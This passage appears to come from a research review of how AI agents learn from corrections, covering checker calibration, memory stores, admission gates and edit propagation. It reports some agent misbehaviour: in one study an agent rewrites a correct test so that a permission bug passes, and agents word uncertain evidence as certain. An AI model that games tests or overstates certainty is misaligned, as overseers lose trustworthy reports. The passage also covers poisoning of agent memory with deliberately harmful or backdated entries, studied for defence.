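A refuted diagnosis is about a third as likely to be right as the average diagnosis. Confirmation is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right, because almost half of the confirmed diagnoses were wrong. Flags differ little from refutations, and Chen recommends treating them alike. Together they caught about 56% of the wrong diagnoses but also rejected about 17% of the right ones.

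At these rates, the same checker would do harm with a better agent. If the agent were right 90% of the time, the checker would reject about 6 wrong answers and 15 right ones in every 100, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. A company should therefore measure how often its checker is correct on its own agent's answers before acting on rejections.

Rejecting a diagnosis doesn't supply the right one. The verdict leaves the ranking unchanged, and for 30% of patients the right disease wasn't among the 30 candidates, so choosing again from the list couldn't have helped them. The verdict is best used to decide which patients need a closer look. Combining it with the first call's confidence raised AUROC for this purpose from 0.726 to 0.780, while fixed rules applied to the same evidence lowered it.

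The instructions given to a checking agent also affect how well its confidence matches accuracy. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 coding tasks, then asked a separate agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, whose solutions were right 35% of the time, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose solutions were right 27% of the time. Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost.

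GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for working solutions and 12 for faulty ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. Rescaling its original estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, but their AUROC was only 0.58, so they were hardly more useful than a constant guess. Claude's estimates fell twice as much for faulty solutions as for working ones, so it did get better at telling them apart, unless the difference is due to chance.

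An agent's confidence during a task may not be a reliable guide to its accuracy. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the agent's step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in long tasks.

Another kind of checker compares the answer with the one the model gives without documents. In Setiawan's test, abstaining when the two conflicted cut answers based on false passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. This check works poorly for curated knowledge. It accepts whatever is in the entry when the model has no confident answer of its own, as with most private facts, and it would reject an entry that an expert wrote to correct the model's own wrong answer.

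### Low certainty, plain statement

Readers often act on an agent's sentences without checking its confidence score, so the wording needs calibrating too. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, tested four open-weight agents on 65 medical questions from recent Cochrane reviews, which summarise the trials of a treatment. The reviews rate the certainty of their evidence, and each rating has matching language, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. The agents searched the literature and wrote answers, which another model graded.

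The agents usually stated about the right level of certainty, but many then described the effect as if there were no doubt, such as by writing that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty. Depending on the agent, the wording did not match the level of certainty in 19% to 33% of answers. In 92% of these mismatches, the stated level itself was acceptable. The mismatch rate was 48% where certainty was low and 10% where it was high.

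Agents still overstated effects when they had the right source. Of the 639 answers whose agent had read the review, only 2.3% failed overall, but 18% worded the effect too strongly. That 18% could fall once doctors have reviewed the grading, because many of the answers marked as overstatements simply report little or no difference, and Gumus leaves open whether those should be penalized. A second grading model from another family gave almost the same rate of wording failures.

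Mohammadi saw the same fault after telling models to stay within their material. One model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". A stronger grading model flagged an added or strengthened claim in 17% of Haiku's answers to parts the material covered and 19% of Llama's, compared with 2% and 8% for the weaker grader. An expert who writes that an INSERT into MSEG "can" vanish should therefore check that the agent doesn't say it will.

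*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It rescales the model's confidence using graded answers, then rewrites the response with hedging phrases that match the new figure, so any error in that figure carries over into the wording.

### Calibration before and after human correction

No published study appears to have measured an agent's calibration before and after experts corrected its knowledge base. Such a study would need to record the agent's stated confidence and grade its answers on the same held-out tasks both times.

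The nearest work, *Knowing What You Know* (2026), uses human corrections for a different purpose. It tests how to choose which answers people should review when they can review only 20% of them. Choosing by the model's raw confidence left 36.3% of the answers needing correction unreviewed, while choosing by a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer left 29.1%. The result shows that a better-calibrated estimate can direct reviewers to more of the errors, but it does not show that their corrections improve the next estimate. *CALIBER* (2026) compares a model's confidence before and after its own reasoning, with no human involved.

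Tran's trivia experiment comes close to testing whether confidence matches accuracy once context is supplied. It recorded the models' stated confidence before and after a scripted user corrected them. But the models were answering the same questions they had just been corrected on, so even a perfect match between confidence and accuracy wouldn't show that they could judge their answers to new questions.

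## Tests of whether corrections carry over to new tasks

"Reuse" can mean three things. An agent may open an old entry again, which is all that the reuse ratio in *Demand-Driven Context* counts. It may get a task right after being corrected on that same task. Or it may solve a new task that it would have failed without an earlier correction, and only this is transfer.

In the MSEG example, an agent that flags the write when it reviews the same routine again has solved a repeated task. If it flags a write to MSEG in a program it has never seen, the correction has transferred, though the agent is still applying the same fact. Catching a write to a different replaced table would be harder, because no entry mentions that table. Most published tests measure whether a recorded fact or procedure helps with a new task, and very few measure whether the agent can handle a case that no entry covers.

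### Repeated questions and new ones

Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, measured repetition and transfer with the same agent. The agent used GPT-4o to answer questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The questions covered 11 databases and came from the development set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. On half of the questions, a reviewer explained each mistake until the query was right, and the agent stored the question, the query and the lessons it drew.

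| Questions | Right before learning | Right after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions again | 32.9% | 81.7% |
| New questions about the same databases | 32.4% | 51.3% |

The agent gained 48.8 points on repeated questions and 18.9 on new ones, so rerunning only the corrected questions would have made the benefit look more than two and a half times as large. Much of the transfer didn't depend on the lessons. An agent that stored only the questions and their correct queries reached 49.4% on new questions, about two points less than the agent that also stored lessons. For a simpler agent that couldn't choose what to retrieve, adding lessons lowered the score from 47.0% to 43.7%.

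The "human feedback" came from a second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the right query and the benchmark's expert notes.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents through the same 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank four times. After each failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Without memory, it solved 22 in the first round and didn't improve.

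Any transfer between tasks should have appeared in the first round, because by the later tasks the store already held lessons from most of the others. Yet Sonnet solved only four more tasks than it had without memory, and Mistral Large solved three more (9 against 6). Chance could easily produce these differences. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one help little with the rest. They also point out that the agent can't just replay an old answer, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time, but the later rounds still test repeated tasks.

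*Learning by Doing* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its agents used skills that software had compiled from a "teacher" agent's runs. The skills raised success by 17.0 points on 40 tasks the teacher had always passed, but by only 0.6 points on 30 tasks it had never passed. The tasks the teacher passed were also easier, which may account for part of the difference.

### A split built around shared facts

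With a random split like the one Cook and colleagues used, an agent may fail a new question either because it can't apply what it learned or because no earlier question taught the fact it needs. Agrawal, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Living Context Graphs*, ruled out the second cause by choosing questions according to the facts needed to answer them.

The researchers took 499 questions from three BIRD databases, on trading cards, toxic chemicals and thrombosis patients. The agent could see table and column names but not what users meant by their terms. For example, a card in the trading card database has "incredibly powerful foils" if two particular identifier columns are both filled in. An author listed the facts needed to answer each question. The researchers then held out 146 questions whose required facts each appeared in at least one of the other 353, the learning questions.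 One held-out question asks for a list of the cards with powerful foils, while the learning questions that use the same fact ask for a count, a percentage and the most common visual effect.

The agent worked through the 353 learning questions. When software marked an answer wrong, the agent explored the data and tried again, up to ten times, without ever seeing the correct query. It fixed 148 of its 178 wrong answers this way, a much higher rate than Tran's model achieved on trivia questions when told only that its answer was wrong. Having several tries and being able to look at the data probably both helped.

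After each success, the agent wrote a rule stating what it had been missing, usually the definition of a metric or a reporting convention. A separate model call, the admission gate, then accepted or rejected the rule for the store. Finally, the researchers froze the store and tested the agent on the held-out questions. The model was Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

| What the agent had | Held-out questions right (of 146) |
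|---|---|
| Names of tables and columns | 19 |
| Automatic descriptions of the columns | 20 |
| Learned rules, no admission gate | 29 |
| Five similar learning questions with their correct queries | 35 |
| BIRD's own hints for each question | 38 |
| Learned rules that passed the gate | 53 |
| Rules learned from the held-out questions as well | 87 |

Adding the rules that passed the gate raised the agent's correct answers from 20, with descriptions alone, to 53, a gain of 33 (95% confidence interval 21 to 45). The score rose on all three databases. This is good evidence of transfer, since the agent had never worked on these questions.

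The last row shows results on the same 146 questions when the agent had already learned from them. This added 67 correct answers, about twice as many as learning from other questions. So about half of the possible benefit carried over, even though the split guaranteed that the agent could learn each fact from some other question. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the card database to facts that the agent failed to match to new wording.

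A company would probably see a smaller gain on its ordinary work. The held-out questions all depended on conventions missing from the database, which is why the starting score was so low. New tasks may also need facts that nobody has taught the agent. Some of the rules may describe how BIRD's answer key is written more than how people use the data.

The agent did almost as well when it learned from the questions in batches of about 20 (52 right instead of 53). On the chemicals database, its score stopped rising after 40 of the 101 learning questions, because the later ones added no new facts needed for the held-out questions. Further corrections can therefore stop helping with a given set of tasks. The graph in the paper's title, which stores routes from users' words to the right entries, made answers cheaper and faster but no more accurate.

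### What the admission gate kept out

Without the gate, the store held 909 rules instead of 764. The extra rules, about a sixth of the total, cut the held-out score from 53 to 29. The score on the learning questions also fell, from 269 to 207 of 353. Ungated rules did worse than showing the agent five solved examples. This may help explain why lessons added so little in the experiment by Cook and colleagues, who had no such gate.

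Agrawal and colleagues give an example of what the gate should catch. A question asks for a name, but the answer key contains only an identification number. An agent that learns faithfully from this case will write a rule to return numbers, and the rule will break other queries that were correct. Rerunning the original question wouldn't expose the problem, because the rule produces the answer in the key.

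The researchers intend a human to approve rules in real use, but they used a model instead in the experiment. They didn't measure how often the model and a human reviewer would agree, so the experiment shows that filtering can matter a great deal, but not that experts would filter as well as the model did.

Good rules may also interfere with one another, though the evidence is weak. The agent had answered about 320 of the 353 learning questions correctly at some point, on the first try or after retries, but with the finished store it got only 269 right, failing around 50 that it had once solved. When the researchers added rules from the held-out questions, the score on the learning questions fell by another eight. They treat this as interference, but they ran each condition only once, and scores vary by a question or two per database between runs. When the agent also had BIRD's hints, the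 same addition raised the score by eight.

In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), an agent using a memory method called ReasoningBank at first improved on held-out tasks as it stored more experience, but then got worse. Agents using a second method kept improving on held-out tasks, but with both methods, agents lost some of their performance on earlier tasks.

The agent in *Living Context Graphs* learned from automated verdicts that always matched the answer key, not from human corrections. A human reviewer will sometimes reject a right answer or overlook a wrong one, so the result is a rough upper bound on what right-or-wrong verdicts could teach this agent. An expert might do better by stating the missing convention in one sentence, which would spare the agent up to eight attempts at guessing it, but the experiment can't show whether that happens.

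### Playbooks learned from answers and error messages

ACE, the playbook method from Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), also separates learning tasks from test tasks. The same model attempts a task, reflects on what went right or wrong, and adds short lessons to a playbook. ACE adds lessons individually because rewriting the whole playbook can destroy its contents. With an earlier method, a model once shrank its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

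On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, a playbook built from the training tasks and their correct answers raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average test score from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without those answers, using only the results of running its code, the model reached 57.2%. GPT-5.1 gained less, rising from 54.2% to about 61% on the easier part of the test.

An agent can tell from a crash that something is wrong with its code, but a wrong label on a number in a financial report produces no error message. On a test of such labels, the playbook helped much less when the correct answers weren't available.

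| How the model learned to label financial reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7% |
| Playbook from training tasks, with answers | 78.3% |
| Playbook from training tasks, without answers | 71.1% |
| Playbook updated during the test, without answers | 67.3% |

A company's private facts are more like the labels than the code. If an agent queries the wrong table for stock data, the query may still run without an error, so someone who knows the data has to point out the mistake.

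The researchers also tested bad feedback by having a model deliberately insert harmful lessons during playbook construction. Accuracy fell to 66.7% with harmful feedback at every step, but was 76.1% with it at every fifth step, where most of the gain remained. Deliberately harmful lessons may be easier to ignore than an expert's plausible mistake, though, and no person gave feedback in any of these tests. Pham and colleagues improved results by cutting down ACE playbooks, which is another reason to filter what an agent learns.

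### Comparing a corrected memory with no memory

If an agent does better with a corrected entry than with the old one, that may only mean the old entry was harmful. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, tested for this by giving DeepSeek agents a new task in three conditions: with the record of a failed attempt at a related task, with the same record after a successful correction, and with no record. The tasks came from ThinkingBox, which contains insurance and consulting workflows, and APEX, which contains work in banking, law and consulting. The table gives the number of new tasks solved out of 100 when records were provided in full.

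| Test | No record | Failed attempt | Corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox | 42 | 23 | 67 |
| APEX, with earlier files carried over | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| APEX, text only | 47 | 45 | 45 |

On ThinkingBox, the agent scored 44 points higher with the corrected record than with the failed one, but only 25 points higher than with no record. Of the 46 tasks it got wrong with the failed record and right with the corrected one, it had solved 22 with no record. On those 22, the failed record had caused the error and the correction removed it. Such corrections help if the store already contains a bad entry, but they aren't a reason to build one.

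The ThinkingBox tasks share procedures. An agent must open a ticket, act on it and then close it. With the corrected records, violations of this sequence fell from 55 to 2, even when the new customer needed a different decision. In one APEX case, the earlier user had approved a valuation that discounted cash flows over full years, but the new request specified mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both versions and delivered the full-year one because that approach was marked as user-approved in its notes. The MSEG entry includes a condition for when it applies, which is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but Zhang and Lin haven't yet tested whether such conditions help.

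Simulated users supplied the corrections, and they could see which automated checks the agent had failed. The ThinkingBox result is also less certain than a result from 100 independent tasks would be, because many of its tasks belong to the same families.

Other memory methods can also do worse than no memory. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% of GAIA's general-assistant questions correctly without memory. The paper's method for sharing experience between agents raised this to 52.2%, but every competing memory method scored below 48.2%.

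### Other models and other job roles

In the banking experiment, each model also did better with rules the other had written. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the store Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. But the agents were working on the same 97 tasks that had produced the stores, so the experiment showed transfer between models without testing transfer to new tasks.

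Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested skills on new tasks across models and job roles. Their benchmark has 382 workplace tasks from six roles, such as data scientist and project manager, and automated tests check the results. Skills that software revised using runs from several models scored 73.1% on test tasks. Skills revised using a single model's runs scored between 36.0% and 59.4%.

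A skill for handling PDFs transferred badly between roles. A version revised on project managers' tasks raised scores on their other tasks by 11.7 points, and a version revised for data scientists raised scores on theirs by 6.2 points. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries and data scientists wanted data they could load into a program, so advice that suited one group hindered the other. This is only one skill, but a company that shares a corrected entry between departments should test it in each.

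Improvement on the tasks a skill was learned from was a poor predictor of improvement on held-out tasks. With one revision method, scores rose by 14.9 points on the learning tasks but fell by 2.7 on held-out tasks. With another method and more varied experience, scores rose by 3.7 points on the learning tasks and 18.0 on held-out tasks.

### Corrections from real users

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, come closest to testing human correction, because they started from real conversations. In 32 long transcripts of people working with coding agents, they found 142 cases of a user correcting the agent. They turned some of these into 19 held-out tasks and built a set of rules from the rest. The tasks had 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files, and didn't mention the preferences they tested.

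Six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks on average without the rules and 55.0% with all the rules in the context. Compliance rose to 70.1% when the researchers also specified when each rule applied and had software check the agent's work against it. So real users' corrections changed what agents did on later tasks, although agents often failed to follow a rule even when it was in the context.

These rules are preferences, however, and an agent can follow a preference without learning anything new about the company. Following them also doesn't always improve the work. In a larger experiment with simulated users, TellOnce reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's preference violations on one benchmark from 100% of cases without memory to 39.2%, but the model's task score rose only from 77.8 to 78.5. On another benchmark, SWE-Together, the paper reports better work on new coding tasks after the agent had learned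 from feedback on earlier ones.

### How to test transfer from human correction

No published experiment seems to have measured whether human experts' corrections to facts help an agent with new tasks. A company could run one with its existing work if it chose the test tasks before the corrections began and hid them from the experts. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) set test tasks aside in a similar way to study automated learning. It used 16 tasks for learning and 12 for its gate, and left 86 untouched until the end. Success on the untouched tasks rose by 9 to 17 points, but only where they still contained the kind of failure that the memory repaired.

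The company would also save a copy of the store. After a few months of corrections, it would run the same model with the same tools on the locked tasks, using the saved copy, the corrected store and no store. The agent shouldn't be able to edit either store during the test, and the graders shouldn't know which store, if any, it had. The tasks would be divided into four groups, each testing something different.

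| Tasks | What a change in the score would measure |
|---|---|
| Tasks the experts corrected | Repetition |
| New tasks that need a corrected fact | Transfer of that fact |
| New tasks in the same field whose facts nobody corrected | Transfer beyond what the entries contain |
| Unrelated tasks the agent already handled well | Interference |

The test needs far more than nine incidents. If the new store turned 15% of the tasks from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the company would need about 155 tasks in that group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running each task several times would help separate the effect of the store from the model's ordinary variation. The company could also check the logs to see whether the agent had opened the corrected entries.

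This comparison would show whether the corrections helped, but not whether they were the best use of the experts' time. To test that, a second team could spend the same number of hours writing entries without seeing the agent's failures. Adding a third store, built from the same failures but using only automated verdicts, as in *Living Context Graphs*, would show how much the experts' explanations add. If the agent also stated its confidence in every answer, the same runs would provide the missing measurement of calibration before and after human correction.

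## Turning one correction into a lasting and safe edit

An expert who rejects an answer usually comments on that answer alone: "No, that INSERT does nothing after the conversion." The knowledge base needs a statement that also applies to the next routine, sits in a file the agent will open, and doesn't spoil answers that were already right. In September 2026, Meta described using software to do most of this work for its compliance agent. The agent reads from more than 200 linked text files. Some record how the company has decided to interpret a question, and others, called recipes, give the steps of an analysis. Each file lists the files it depends on and the files that use it, so software can trace what an edit might affect.

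### Missing fact or faulty procedure

Meta's software first sorted corrections by what the expert did in the conversation. It attributed the error to missing information in the store if the expert supplied information, and to a faulty recipe if the expert redirected the agent. This failed because correcting a conclusion can expose either problem. The current version extracts each point the expert made, lists every file the agent loaded, and then reads the knowledge files to check whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from its source materials.

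| Finding | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The materials contained the right answer | Faulty procedure | Edit a recipe |
| The materials did not contain it | Missing knowledge | Add or change a knowledge file |
| Experts disagree about the right answer | Ambiguity | People discuss it |

In the MSEG case, the search missed the right notes. Meta's test would attribute this failure to the procedure if "materials" means the whole store. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) uses a similar test but considers only the passages the search returned, so it would classify the same failure as missing evidence. It's safer to record whether the fact was absent from the store, present but unopened, or opened and misused, because each needs a different repair.

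*CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, describes a test that takes more resources. Where possible, the test reruns the failed case while varying the model, the written instructions and the tools independently. If the reruns don't isolate a cause, the case can keep the label "unknown".

Meta doesn't report how often its diagnoses are right, and results elsewhere are poor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the best automated method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a more structured method using GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 raised the share of failures categorized correctly from about 20% to about 44%. Current models would probably do better, and one agent's reading of a few files should be easier to diagnose than a long log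 from several agents.

An edit based on a wrong diagnosis can strengthen the fault. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) planted a bad rule in a small model's instructions, telling it to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". The same model then saw the failure and the right answer, wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions. In 12 such cases, it never identified the rule as wrong. In six of them, it wrote that the agent had failed to follow the rule, although the agent had followed it. None of the revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

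### From the diagnosis to an approved edit

Meta's software checks the links between files, conflicts with existing positions, length and duplication, then drafts the smallest change that should fix the problem. The draft then goes through five stages.

1. A separate agent reads only the changed lines, without the reasons for them, and looks for contradictions and broken edge cases.
2. A linter, an ordinary program with fixed rules, looks for broken links, oversized files, duplicate identifiers and circular dependencies.
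3. In a replay test, the agent repeats the original task without knowing that this is a test. Another model compares the new answer with the expert's feedback, without knowing what changed.
4. In regression tests, the agent answers a set of benchmark questions in separate sessions, and software looks for answers that have got worse.
5. A human expert reviews the edit and the record of these checks. After approval, the original task and its right answer join the regression tests.

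If the replay or a regression test fails, the software drafts the edit again.

The replay test has the same weakness as the third attempt in incident 6, because an edit that just copies the expert's answer into a file will pass. Hiding the change from the judge prevents favouritism but doesn't solve this. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system for questions about sports data in which a separate model rejects edits that hard-code an example or extend a rule without support. The system then compares the edited version with the old one on held-out questions, and keeps the old one if the scores are nearly tied.

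Reading only the changed lines also limits Meta's reviewing agent. It can notice that an edit contradicts itself, but it can't recognise a false fact that looks reasonable. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts with planted errors and could look up lines in the companies' financial statements. It caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. Each figure comes from only 25 faulty drafts, but together they clearly show that a reviewing agent needs the source as well as the edit.

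Meta reports that after six weeks its experts found the agent's output useful "almost all the time", that assessments took minutes instead of days, and that no edit had caused a regression. These are the company's own results, mostly without figures. Meta doesn't give the number of corrections, test questions or rejected edits, so "zero regressions" could reflect careful editing or a small set of tests. The only precise result is a measure of efficiency. Tokens per turn fell by about 80% after the files were reorganised.

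### Whether saved cases protect earlier fixes

The best test of saved cases comes from BMO, a Canadian bank. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains the written skills of an agent auditing documents in mortgage applications. A model proposes changes, and software admits only those that pass its checks. The researchers replayed feedback from four successive 15-day periods, with 210 cases in each, and compared keeping the cases the system had already solved with discarding them.

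Over the four rounds, the score on earlier cases fell from 85.7% to 70% without the saved cases but stayed near 84% with them. The final gap was 13.8 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 18), so later edits had been undoing earlier repairs. This supports the old practice of storing a case with each ripple-down rule. Keeping the cases didn't noticeably reduce what the system learned from new feedback. But the model also saw some saved cases while it rewrote the skills, so the experiment doesn't show how much the testing alone contributed. In the main results, a case also counts as solved if at least one of three runs gets it right, which is a lenient standard for an auditor.

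An edit can have a good average score and still make one kind of case worse. In one run, Shu and colleagues' software rejected four of nine candidate edits whose overall scores looked good, because each had made results noticeably worse in one of three categories.

The same study directly measured what expert editing adds, which is rarely done. On 210 new cases, skills that a model wrote from the bank's policies scored 23.3%. The same skills scored 60.0% after experts reviewed and edited them, and 80.0% after ESCROW revised them. ESCROW still needs experts in deployment to flag the wrong decisions and supply the outcomes it learns from.

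Editing sound instructions in response to one failure can do more harm than good. In He's first experiment, such edits repaired 28% of the small model's failures and broke 31% of its right answers. Since most answers had been right, accuracy fell by 19 points. About half of the loss came from answers that ran too long or used the wrong format. In a second experiment, the editor couldn't change the format rules, and the same model's edits broke only 5% to 7% of right answers. When each edit was restricted to one part of the instructions, one model's edits broke slightly fewer right answers and another's broke more. The case for small edits is therefore weaker than the case for saved tests.

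An accurate lesson can also be too broad. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made ten routine repairs to outdated software tests, then saved a note saying to fix the test rather than the code. It later encountered a correct test that had exposed a broken permission check. With the note in its context, the agent noticed the bug but rewrote the test to accept an unknown role deleting data. Without the note, it left the test alone and reported the bug.

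Rerunning the ten original repairs wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the note was right for all of them. A curator should therefore save both the case that prompted the new entry and a case where the entry doesn't apply. The curator can also write into the entry when it applies. In an example from *Kintsugi* (2026), whose agents follow explicit rules, an agent tries to put an object into a closed container. The repair adds an "open" step that applies only when the container is closed, rather than a general reminder to open containers.

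### Spreading one edit across a dictionary

The same mistake often appears in many entries. For example, engineers at Bosch name semiconductor tests with strings of abbreviations, and a wrong definition of one abbreviation introduces an error into the description of every test that uses it. In *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) present RAID, which tries to apply an expert's edit to every entry where it belongs.

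Suppose an expert changes "glass layer 1" to "high-precision glass layer" in one test's description. RAID infers that the expert has redefined the abbreviation GLS1 and proposes a new definition. Once the expert approves it, RAID searches for other tests that use GLS1 and drafts new descriptions for them, which the expert can accept, reject or edit.

For a public test, the researchers used RxTerms, a list of drug names that also combine reusable parts. One model wrote descriptions of 240 ingredients and another introduced faults into them. RAID then received each repair as though an expert had made it. A third of the edits corrected a confusion with a related drug, a third made a vague description specific, and the rest changed only the wording, so they didn't need to spread. RAID classified the purpose of 239 edits correctly. It spread 159 edits and found all 2,744 drug names they affected.

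The search also returned 139 names that it should not have matched, all from six edits. After a correction to tretinoin, it returned 43 entries for isotretinoin, a different drug whose name contains "tretinoin". The revision step could have skipped them, but it rewrote 42 descriptions that were already correct. Across the six edits, it rewrote 115 such descriptions.

The researchers attribute all 139 errors to overlapping names. That explains isotretinoin, but "lisdexamfetamine" doesn't contain "dextroamphetamine", so the search must sometimes have been looser than plain text matching. RAID's average precision was 98.6%, but the errors were concentrated, with 43 false matches from one edit and none from 153 others. The benchmark already records which ingredients each drug contains, so an exact lookup could have avoided all the errors.

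In normal use, the expert would see the 42 wrong descriptions before they took effect, but the user study didn't measure whether the expert would notice them. In the study, four semiconductor experts each made at least two corrections in Bosch's own dictionary. They rated RAID's understanding of their intent at 4 out of 5. But they worried about how far a change would reach, and they found it slow to review proposals one by one, even when they were right. They also suggested that a change to GLS1 should prompt RAID to consider GLS2 and GLS3. This would save more work, but a wrong inference could damage more entries.

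### Entries that go out of date

Software can check some entries against the systems they describe. Yavin, Zadok and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain*, tested such checks in October at Sola Security. Their agent could search statements extracted from a company's security documents and query the current state of its systems. In one task, a report listed a database as having no automated backups, but the live settings no longer matched. The agent pointed out the conflict in 97% of 30 such tasks.

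All of those tasks contained a conflict, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. An agent that looked up both sources and always reported a conflict would have scored 100%. The agent's score of 0.83 out of 1 on a separate set of 32 tasks is slightly reassuring, because half of the systems in that set complied with a policy and half didn't, so it couldn't have scored that high by always finding fault. The researchers also didn't score which source the agent trusted after noticing a conflict.

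A curator can set an expiry rule for entries that can't be checked against the live settings, such as why two ledgers exist or who approves an exception. In *Incident Memory*, Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026) sort entries by how quickly they are likely to change and give each class a half-life, the time in which an entry loses half its weight in a search.

| Class | Example | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
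| Structural | How a database table is organised | 5 years |
| Behavioural | A seasonal pattern | 2 years |
| Contextual | How a team works | 90 days |
| Ephemeral | A note about one incident | 7 days |

An entry's score is its similarity to the question, multiplied by a factor that halves with each half-life:

Score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

Suppose an engineer asks about a delayed update to the orders table. A structural entry on how the table is partitioned is 180 days old and has a similarity of 0.70. An ephemeral note about a deployment freeze is 14 days old and has a similarity of 0.90. The structural entry has a half-life of five years, or 1,825 days, so it scores 0.70 × 2^(−180/1,825), or about 0.65. The note has a half-life of seven days, so it scores 0.90 × 2^(−14/7), or about 0.23, and ranks below the older entry. If somebody had filed the note as structural, it would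 score about 0.90 and rank first long after the freeze had ended, a risk that Agrawal and Suresh Babu acknowledge.

On an artificial store of 1,000 entries, an average of 53% of the top five results were relevant with separate half-lives, compared with 46% with no expiry and 39% with a single half-life. A single half-life may therefore be worse than no expiry, since it hides stable facts along with stale ones.

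The system also returns only the newest unexpired entry of each class on a topic. It returned no stale facts in the test, compared with 36% for an ordinary wiki-style store, but the researchers say the design guarantees this result. The rule doesn't detect a change that nobody has recorded, and it would hide a correct entry behind a newer mistake.

### A false entry that nothing contradicts

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured what models do when an outdated entry is the only information they have. For example, a user asks the agent to book "my usual airline", but the stored airline is no longer the right one. Four small Qwen3 models acted on the outdated value in 92% to 100% of cases. They had to choose one of three options, so they couldn't decline, and nothing in the context suggested that the entry was wrong. A stronger model would have had no better evidence,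 so a person or program outside the model has to check the entry against its source.

Contradicting evidence often keeps a model from following an outdated note, but not always. When the context also contained the current value from an authoritative source, the three larger models ignored a plain outdated note. The researchers then made the note look more credible, partly by giving it a newer date than the current value. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time and the smallest did so 63% of the time. A false date was more persuasive to the larger models because they could read the dates correctly. An entry's date should therefore change only when somebody has checked the fact, not when a program reformats the file.

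Research agents that search for several sources are vulnerable too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), adding one misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. Hu and Ramachandran got nearly perfect accuracy from all four models by resolving the conflict before it reached the model, as a curator does by replacing the old entry.

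### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree because the question is unclear or because they hold different views. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), where experts grade model answers, persistent disagreement often means the written standard is ambiguous, so its developers revise it. Where reasonable experts still disagree, a larger group decides under the same guidelines.

A group decision suits a compliance department, which needs one position. For a disputed medical question or an unexplained outage, it could make the view of a narrow majority look like fact. It would be more accurate to write a single entry that gives both views, who supports each, and what evidence would decide between them. Two separate entries would be riskier, because the agent might retrieve only one. When the evidence supports more than one reading, Meta's agent can also stop during an analysis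 and ask the expert to choose.

Experts can agree on the right answer and still disagree about why the agent missed it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two clinically trained students independently sorted 500 responses from a medical model into three types of failure. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary failures might be higher. Meta's choice between editing knowledge and editing a recipe depends on the same kind of judgement, and the company doesn't say how often its experts would make the same choice.

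### Reviewers who approve without checking

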